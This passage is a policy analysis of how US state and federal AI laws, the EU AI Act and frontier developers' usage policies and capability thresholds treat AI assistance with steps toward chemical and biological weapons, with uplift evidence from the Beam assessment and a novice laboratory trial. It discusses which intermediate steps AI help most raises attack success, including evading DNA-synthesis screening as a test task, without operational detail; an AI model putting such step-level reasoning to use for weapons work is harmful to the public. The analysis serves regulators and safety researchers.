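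The FRONTIER Act limits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. It includes the states' exclusion, and it covers only assistance that is not publicly available. The second limit may be broader than its drafters intended. Under a literal reading, help from a chatbot that anyone can use is publicly available, so the definition would not cover assistance from the most popular models. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the clause with almost no effect. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the exclusion's wording about foundation models.

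"Assistance" is also broader than "information". A user whose experiment has failed might describe the result and ask what went wrong. The answer would use general principles found in textbooks, but nobody has published a diagnosis of that user's experiment. Troubleshooting is therefore the form of help with intermediate steps that the exclusion is least likely to cover.

### Duties on companies instead of bans on answers

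A model can give a dangerous answer without its developer breaking any of these laws. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests for them and reduces the risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not specify which chemistry questions a model may answer.

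Companies therefore mostly decide for themselves what counts as assistance, through the capability thresholds in their own policies. If a company promises to block help with certain intermediate steps, the law requires it to "comply with" that promise. The company may still change the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois take the same approach, with some additions. Illinois will require large developers to publish frameworks and commission annual independent audits from 2028. Both states require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company would probably not have to report a plot that the police stopped, even if its model had given the plotters expert-level help, because the laws define these incidents to include harm only after a catastrophic risk has materialised.

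The FRONTIER Act would give the government more say. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the very largest developers would need licensed outside reviewers to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a reviewer could count help to drug researchers as a benefit. The state laws don't require a company to consider how much its precautions hinder scientists.

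The bill's emergency powers come closest to banning particular answers. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order could apply to "particular purposes or uses". It could in principle stop a model from helping with one type of laboratory work while leaving its other uses available. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill as introduced, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

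### Specialised biological models

All of the American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces this threshold to the 2023 executive order. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act includes it.

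The American company EvolutionaryScale, for example, used about 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model it released in 2024. That is roughly ten times the order's biological threshold and about one hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Even a much larger version might fall outside the state laws, because they cover only models trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output".

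These models matter because they work on the data stage of the production chain, before a laboratory has made anything. A general chatbot might also operate one for a novice. The state laws and the federal bill exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer could argue that the material contribution came from the specialised tool rather than the chatbot. The counterargument is that the chatbot materially helped a novice who could not have used the tool alone, which seems more persuasive the harder the tool is to use.

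It is disputed whether EU rules apply to biological models. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover only *general-purpose* models, which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3, a biological model, exceeds that training threshold but generates proteins, so it doesn't meet the output criterion.

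*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3 does meet the Act's definition. One of the Act's recitals gives this position some support, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind courts. However, a judge may consider designing many kinds of protein a single task, even if a biologist would see it as many.

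Winning that argument would not be enough to bring the model under the Act's strictest rules. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, about ten times what ESM3 used, so the Commission would have to designate the model individually. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. That exemption makes sense for a university's experimental tool, but it depends on the developer's purpose, which a harmful user may not share.

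A lower threshold for biological models would close part of the gap but burden small laboratories whose models pose no danger. Computing power is a poor measure of biological risk because a model's training data matters at least as much as how long it trained. A rule based on training data, like the proposal to restrict measurements of dangerous traits in pathogens, would be more precise.

### Other proposals in Congress

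An amendment that the House Rules Committee received in June 2026 refers to AI's potential to "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon. The clause has no casualty figure and doesn't require the help to be expert-level or unpublished, so only the word "substantially" separates dangerous help from ordinary chemistry.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) focuses on stopping a system after a covered incident, when the Department of Homeland Security could order it slowed or shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a model that was inexpensive to train but unusually good at biology, regardless of what the model helped people do.

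Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries. "Weaponisation" could include help with chemical and biological weapons, but a company would learn very little from the word about which laboratory steps count.

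Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 reportedly names biological weapons but not chemical ones. This choice has a reasonable argument behind it. Organisms reproduce, so a biological attack could spread much further than a chemical one, and laws on precursors and their suppliers already make large chemical stocks hard to hide. But a chemical attack in a crowded place could easily pass a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the state laws cover that risk. If the reports are right and Congress let such a law override the states, companies would lose a legal reason to plan for chemical weapons, though they could still do so under their own policies.

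None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and what they will do about AI is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Objections to the scope

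The main complaint about New York's original act was vagueness. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Switching to California's definition made the two states' laws more consistent, but "expert-level" and "materially contribute" are still imprecise. Defenders can reply that vague terms do less damage in a law about planning than in a ban on speech, because a company mainly has to explain and follow its own approach. New York's financial regulator can also issue rules to clarify the terms. This defence is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders rely on similar wording and carry very large penalties.

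Technology companies also object to different rules in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. It covers state AI laws in general and does not measure the cost of rules on weapons.

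California, New York and Illinois currently define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. A company that assesses the risk for California can therefore reuse most of that assessment in New York and Illinois, although it still faces different deadlines and audit rules.

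The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. In November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would allow stronger state laws. A state might then be able to lower the harm threshold or drop the public-availability exclusion, which would give companies a stronger argument that the rules conflict. The revised text had not been published by the end of the month, so the bill's definition might also change.

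Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 falls far short of protecting the public from catastrophic risks. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a report commissioned by Newsom that found growing evidence that AI models add to the CBRN risk from novices. That evidence supports asking companies to do more, but it doesn't by itself show that the definition should cover more steps, because a law with the same definition could require much stronger precautions.

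Another objection is that the laws cover too few companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act's focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models" in his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This focus spares small firms paperwork they can't easily afford, and the largest models are a sensible place to look first for new abilities. But smaller models tend to catch up as training methods improve. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not use that power to add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

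### The four sample requests under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to consider whether its model answering a given kind of request adds to the model's catastrophic risk. No single request triggers the Act. Each part of the definition of catastrophic risk excludes some requests from consideration.

A general chatbot trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered for all four requests, but a small biological design tool isn't covered for any of them, even if the user wants help with an end product.

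All four requests can meet the requirement that assistance be **"in the development or release"** of a weapon, since a person building one may need textbook knowledge as well as a precursor. This is true whether or not the precursor or gene sequence is on a legal list. A vaccine maker's request about a live pathogen does not meet the requirement, because the company is not developing a weapon. But an AI developer assesses its model before releasing it and cannot know who will ask, so it has to consider that some users may lie about their purpose.

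An exclusion for publicly available information covers textbook knowledge, a listed gene sequence that the model copies from a public database, and help making a listed precursor by a published method. It would normally also cover a general account of how an end product works, but not unpublished advice on producing it. For an unlisted technique, it covers a standard protocol but not troubleshooting a particular user's failed attempt. If the model combines published steps into a new sequence, it is uncertain whether the exclusion applies to any of the first three requests.

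Unpublished help with an end product is the most likely to count as a material contribution to mass harm, provided that the product could hurt more than 50 people at once. Help with a precursor or an intermediate counts if the attacker would otherwise have struggled with that step. Rules based on this test can therefore be stricter about an unlisted intermediate that is hard to make than about a listed precursor that is easy to make. A minor improvement to a routine technique is the least likely to count, but a developer would have to decide whether many such improvements together are material.

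Lawful federal government activity does not count as a source of catastrophic risk. A federal laboratory that tests protective equipment could therefore ask for any of the four kinds of help without adding to the developer's legal risk, but a private laboratory doing the same work has no equivalent exclusion.

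## Company policies and capability thresholds

Under the AI laws, developers still mostly decide for themselves which chemical and biological help is too dangerous to give. They record those decisions in usage policies, which bind customers, and in *safety frameworks*, which set out what the developer will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability, known as a *capability threshold*.

When a model approaches a capability threshold, its developer typically protects the model's weights from theft and adds safeguards against misuse, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

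A company's usage policy can apply to a model that hasn't reached a capability threshold, and vice versa. Someone who asks a weak model for help with a nerve agent breaks the usage policy even if the answer is useless, while a powerful model can reach a threshold before it has any customers.

### What "precursors" means in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic forbids customers to design, synthesise, produce, acquire, test or deploy biological and chemical weapons "or their precursors or delivery mechanisms", or to plan their deployment. Its policy does not define "precursor".

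The equivalent clause in the September 2025 version already mentioned precursors, but it named only synthesising or otherwise developing them. The longer list of verbs makes it harder to argue that buying a material or testing a batch falls outside the ban. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the September version, explained changes on hacking, political campaigns and law enforcement but did not discuss weapons.

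It is unclear whether "precursors" means only chemicals intended for weapons. Read broadly, the word covers any chemical that could go into a weapon, whatever the customer wants it for. The policy's structure gives this reading some support. The section on hacking expressly permits authorised security research, but the weapons section has no similar exception for medicine or industry. Another weapons clause bans only *illegally* acquiring or selling weapons, while the clause on chemical and biological weapons omits the word "illegally".

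On a narrower reading, a chemical is a precursor only if someone intends to make a weapon from it. The phrase "their precursors" fits this reading because it ties the precursor to a particular weapon. The section's heading, which prohibits developing or designing weapons, fits it too. The same clause covers explosive devices, so the broad reading would stop a factory from using Anthropic's products to make hydrogen peroxide. The policy also requires human supervision of machines that mix hazardous chemical or biological materials, which would make little sense if it already banned most such work. Anthropic also states that its prohibitions do not rule out any particular industry.

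The narrower reading is therefore more plausible. It makes the policy similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the convention lists the purposes it permits, while Anthropic's customers have to infer which purposes the policy permits.

A separate clause forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. This wording is harder to read as covering only weapons work. In 2025 the policy mentioned only evading detection and countermeasures. The new clause resembles the American rules on dangerous pathogen research, which also depend on what the work does to the organism.

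However, the American rules target changes that make an agent more dangerous, whereas "adjust" also covers reducing a virus's virulence to make a vaccine. Anthropic presumably does not mean to forbid such work, since the clause is under a heading about weapons, but replacing "adjust" with "increase" would make this clear. Some life scientists can apply to the company for looser safeguards on work that its filters block. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with government customers, so a public laboratory that tests protective equipment could have terms that a private one lacks.

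### Other companies' wording

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 is much shorter than Anthropic's. It bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, including chemical and biological ones, and does not mention precursors. Making a precursor for a weapon is presumably part of developing it, so the difference between the two policies may be small. OpenAI's ban on "weapons development" does suggest more clearly that the purpose of the work matters, since running a pesticide factory would not be called weapons development.

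Google's December 2024 policy relies more on lists. Its examples of forbidden content include instructions for synthesising or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. This wording covers a scheduled precursor regardless of the user's aim, but the policy covers an unlisted one only if another part applies, such as its bans on terrorism and illegal activity. Google says it may make exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

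Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models bars dangerous activities involving materials that are subject to the American laws implementing the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions. Referring to these laws is more precise than using an undefined term, but they also cover companies that lawfully declare their Schedule 3 chemicals. The ban applies to such a company only if its work presents a risk of death or bodily harm.

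xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes "creating or planning" chemical or biological weapons in a list of serious crimes that the company tests its models for refusing. The card treats drugs separately, and neither entry mentions precursors. xAI's risk management framework of 2025 came closer to a rule on intermediate steps, because it listed critical steps in making biological weapons for which its models should not give detailed help. xAI may have revised the list since, but the approach has a clear advantage over a ban on "weapons", since a designer can build a filter around named steps. It also publishes a rough guide to which steps an attacker would find difficult.

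A usage policy matters less when anyone can download the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a software licence that places no limits on use. DeepSeek's app has terms of service, but they do not bind someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

### How much of the chain each threshold covers

Capability thresholds depend on what a model could do for the kind of person the company worries about, not on any customer's purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

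A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold covers existing types of weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, Claude Mythos Preview probably reached it.

CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. It must let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs go "end-to-end" from designing an agent to spreading it.

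OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. More generally, High covers models that add to existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open new ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025 and confirmed in May 2026 that the framework is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

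A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, CBRN uplift 1, if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches Amazon's threshold if it lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Creating or obtaining a known type of weapon, and deploying it |
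| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | Everything from design to dissemination of a new weapon |
| OpenAI High | Novices with some relevant training | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a new threat, or a full engineering or synthesis cycle |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any part of developing, preparing or carrying out an attack, if it adds enough expected harm |
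| Amazon | Non-experts with a little scientific education | Production and deployment, reliably |

None of these thresholds is specifically about a single stage, but they differ in how easily help with one stage can count towards them. Such help counts most easily under Google DeepMind's wording, because expected harm rises whenever any step becomes more likely to succeed. In the invented ten-step plan from earlier, help with three steps would raise expected harm nearly sixfold. Such help counts least easily under the part of OpenAI's Critical level about a model working alone, since a model that carried out nine steps and left the tenth to a person would not have completed the cycle.

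The earlier wording of CB-2 covered partial help more readily than the current wording does. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records that the older wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, a model must be able to substitute for a specialist to meet the threshold. A model that greatly sped up one difficult stage for an expert team might have met the old definition, but it would probably not meet the new one if the team still needed a specialist for the rest. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to more closely track the threat it is concerned about, and according to ConductAtlas, it regards the change as a clarification.

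These thresholds also differ from the legal ones. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for events such as the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths but fall far short of the harm that CB-2 describes.

### From thresholds to tests

Companies can't test a whole weapon, so they test parts of the work and then judge the results without a set formula. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes tests for the CBRN uplift 1 threshold that include multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, cloning and gene sequences, and expert-assessed open-ended questions. A lower *alert threshold* gives early warning that a model is getting close to uplift 1. A model can do well on every question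 about single stages and still be unable to guide a novice through all of them.

Amazon has published the most explicit attempt at such a formula. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model. Experts scored each stage of the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The framework defines *material uplift* as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on any one measure. The improvement must appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

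Some of the measures concern a single stage, so help with one stage can be enough for material uplift. But a model reaches Amazon's threshold only if it also meets every other criterion, including one based on the whole plan's estimated chance of success. Amazon can therefore find that a model helps with an intermediate step and still conclude that it is below the threshold.

Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, above the framework's 10% requirement. Yet the model gave no material uplift in chemistry by the framework's definition. A company whose threshold was only "expert-level instruction" would have reported that the model had crossed it.

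The safeguards required once a model crosses a threshold also vary. For CB-1, Anthropic commits to filters, access controls for trusted users and protection of the model's weights. For CB-2, it would extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development as well.

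### What a model is compared with

Uplift is a difference, so each threshold needs a *baseline*, meaning the help a person would have without the model. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the internet of 2021, a 6% chance with the AI models now freely available, and a 7% chance with a new model. The new model makes success three and a half times as likely as it was with the internet of 2021, but only a sixth more likely than with the models already available. Both figures are correct, so a company could justify strict safeguards or none, depending on which baseline it chose.

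Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison groups internet access through a traditional search engine, without the model. This comparison is easy to understand and fairly easy to run, but it is becoming less clear-cut because search engines now offer AI answers and websites contain AI-written text.

**Older technology.** OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools of 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Anthropic's CB-2 gives an example baseline in which a team has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising as models improve, so a company cannot dismiss a danger merely because last year's model posed it too. But nobody can give experiment participants the internet of 2021 or make them forget what they have learned from AI since, so the comparison depends more on expert judgement each year.

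**Existing AI models.** Gupta and colleagues report that Meta's framework includes existing AI in its baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. For *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, companies often compare a new release with the open models already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, compared them with both closed and open models. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, as an attacker might do with a downloaded copy. The trained version was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High capability threshold. The study also found that this version might marginally improve on the biological abilities of existing open models, but did not substantially advance them. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

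The case for comparing a model with existing ones is that withholding it achieves little if an attacker can download something equally good. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by 5% relative to the one before, a company could call each increase immaterial, even though the chance would have risen by 63% overall.

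### The Beam determination

Reflection AI, an American start-up, relied on this kind of comparison when it assessed Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Under the company's Open Safety Framework, a "Limited" rating means that a model neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as Limited for both biological and chemical weapons.

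In biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. Beam scored highest on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, with 61% of answers correct, compared with a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. The next four models scored within about one percentage point of Beam. On two tasks that each covered a single stage, designing DNA fragments for ordering and getting a sequence past a supplier's screening, Beam ranked eleventh of 13. It refused 65% of the high-risk requests in a test set, more than all but one of the other models, and answered 97% of the harmless ones.

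The pathogen score was nearly twice the experts' score, which might have been a reason for concern if the internet were the baseline. But the model led other open models by less than a point. Neither comparison shows that a novice could use the knowledge in a laboratory.

Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. An expert scored the plans, and 17 of the 20 got zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

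The technical report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because every participant had an AI model, so there was no comparison group without one. The many zeros suggest that most novices couldn't produce a complete plan in five hours. They are much weaker evidence about people who have some training or need help with only one stage. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

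Reflection based its chemical determination on less evidence. It relied on an outside assessment and a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. Scores on the test ranged from 59% to 78%, and Beam scored 62%. Reflection describes Beam's chemical knowledge as being at the level of "general, publicly available science". But the test excluded anything too sensitive to publish, so it could not show whether Beam has more dangerous knowledge.

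Reflection argues that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model and find its weaknesses. That is a benefit of release, which the rating does not measure. Reflection also argues that real-world barriers to making a weapon remain, but those barriers apply equally to every model, so they can't show that a particular one is safe. The comparison with other open models supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Beam probably added little to what attackers could already download. The Limited rating does not address whether those models were already too dangerous.

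### Companies as judges of their own models

Critics generally complain that, under these frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also defines the danger, designs the test and decides the result.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how many novices a model must enable to reach its High level, which could be 0.01% of them or all of them. The share matters because, if a million novices tried, a hundred would succeed at the low end of that range and all million at the high end. A percentage would be hard to measure, especially a very small one, but a company could at least publish the number it has in mind.

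gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* makes a criticism about evidence. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The article argues that the difficulty of measuring CB-2 creates a bias towards the answer "not crossed", and it proposes intermediate warning levels. The demand for end-to-end ability probably strengthens this bias, since a model's failure at any stage is a reason to say that it has not arrived. In Anthropic's favour, the article also notes that the company added safeguards aimed at both kinds of weapon anyway. In 2025 it had likewise applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model required them.

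Anthropic concedes much of the general complaint. Its policy states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment is. Anthropic defends flexible wording as necessary while the science is immature, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's answer is mostly procedural. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and the company consults outside experts. Neither answer removes the conflict of interest, because each company still makes the final decision.

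Competition adds to the problem, because a company's safeguards, as well as its measure of uplift, can depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues, coherently, that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops while others continue.

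*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, recommends moving towards a standard definition of "high-risk" biology. The paper introduces the set of test requests that Reflection used. It found that models vary hugely in what they refuse and that a handful of closed models have the strongest protections. Those protections achieve little if equally capable open models answer freely. A standard definition would make companies easier to compare, though somebody would still have to decide where high risk begins.

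### The four sample requests under company rules

Every policy forbids help with an end product for an attack. The hard case is a vaccine maker who needs the live pathogen. Besides its clause on biological weapons, Anthropic's policy bans producing any of a list of items that includes "dangerous materials" and ends with systems designed to deliver lethal force. The vaccine maker's pathogen is arguably a dangerous material under this ban, unless the words about lethal force apply to the whole list and not just the last item.

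Google's ban on instructions for regulated substances is the easiest to apply to a listed precursor or gene sequence, because someone can check a list. It may also cover lawful manufacturers, who would then depend on an exception. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, whether a request is allowed more likely depends on the user's intent. A listed gene sequence fits all three policies badly, since a sequence in a database is neither a substance nor obviously a precursor.

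Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans cover an **unlisted intermediate or technique** if the user is working on a weapon, but normally not otherwise. However, Anthropic's clause on modifying agents could apply to a technique without any mention of a weapon. Seeking **textbook knowledge** breaks these policies only when it is for a forbidden project.

The baseline a company compares its model against affects which kinds of answer it counts as dangerous, although thresholds don't decide whether a model answers any one request. Textbook knowledge adds almost nothing under any baseline. Troubleshooting an unlisted technique can add a lot compared with a search engine, but very little compared with an open model that already does it well. Even an open model's help with an end product would count as adding nothing if the baseline were existing open models that gave the same help.

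## Evidence on which steps AI help changes

To apply most capability thresholds, a company has to judge how much help with one stage of the work adds to the danger of the whole. The argument for counting such help, and so for rules that cover intermediate steps, rests on the multiplication in the earlier ten-step example. If all the steps are necessary and independent, the chance that the plan succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

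P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Doubling any one of these chances doubles P, whether the step comes early or late in the chain.

A hypothetical plan has four steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50%, 50% and 5%. Multiplied together, these give the whole plan a 1% chance of success. An AI model would raise that to 2% if it made one of the 50% steps certain or raised the last step from 5% to 10%.

The chance of completing a step can't exceed 100%, so help with an easy step can't raise it much. With the same numbers, perfect help with the first three steps would raise the overall chance of success from 1% to 5%, while perfect help with the last step alone would raise it to 20%. When one step is much harder than the rest, a rule could focus on that step and leave most ordinary chemistry and biology alone. But the hardest step may differ from person to person, since a novice may get stuck on laboratory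 work that a trained biologist does every week.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, multiplied an actor's chances of success at each step to examine who would be behind a biological attack. They assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, and that the chance of completing a step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve. When there are many steps, the likely attacker is powerful, because weak actors almost never complete them all. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI model that made several steps trivial could therefore change who carries out attacks as well as how often they succeed.

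### Where the multiplication fails

Success at one step is seldom independent of success at the others, and this can make a gain at each step almost disappear by the end. Suppose 1,000 people each try three tasks. A hundred of them are gifted and have a 90% chance of passing each task, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. About 135 people pass each task, and about 73 pass all three, nearly all of them gifted. If an AI model doubles the chances of the 900 to 10%, the number who pass each task rises by a third, to 180. The number who pass all three rises only from 73 to 74, because the people the model helped are still very unlikely to pass every task. If the tasks were independent, the same gain at each step would produce about 2.4 times as many finishers.

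Dependence between steps can also make the gain from AI help larger. A model that taught someone to diagnose failed experiments would help at every later step, so testing only one step would understate its effect.

AI help with one method also matters less when a better method is available. Suppose there are two ways to obtain a material, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 10% of the time. A person who can try both succeeds 82% of the time. If AI doubles the weaker method's chance of success, the total rises only to 84%, so blocking that help would lower it by only two percentage points.

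Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Someone with a 20% chance on each try has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Doubling the chance on each try raises the overall chance to only 92%. AI may help a person with plenty of time more by making each attempt quicker than by making it more likely to work.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on physical steps comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and gave the other 77 both internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,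 with safety classifiers switched off.

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of three tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy research. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

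Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 69% of the AI group succeeding and 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

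Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. In this model, success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate loss) to 2.62 (more than double). The estimated probability that AI helped at least somewhat was about 86%. The researchers ran this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

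The trial also compared the groups on 22 smaller steps within the tasks. The AI group was ahead at every step except completing the DNA assembly task, where it was behind. This is the trial's best evidence that AI helps with intermediate steps, but it is weakened because the 21 favorable results are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead gained at the start of a task carries forward to later steps.

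Transcripts help explain that result. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and named wrong materials. The AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet users did, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

The gap between the gains on individual tasks and on the full sequence is expected, given how the multiplication model fails. If the three core tasks had been independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would have produced a nearly threefold gain overall. The study's statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Part of the difference may be that the same able participants tended to pass several tasks. The 1.42 figure is also a prediction for a typical task of this kind, not the measured gain on these three.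 Time may have mattered too, since a participant who finished the early stages faster with AI could still run out of sessions before the end.

AI may still have helped, even though the final result didn't differ between the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make very large gains from these models unlikely, at least for novices on tasks like these.

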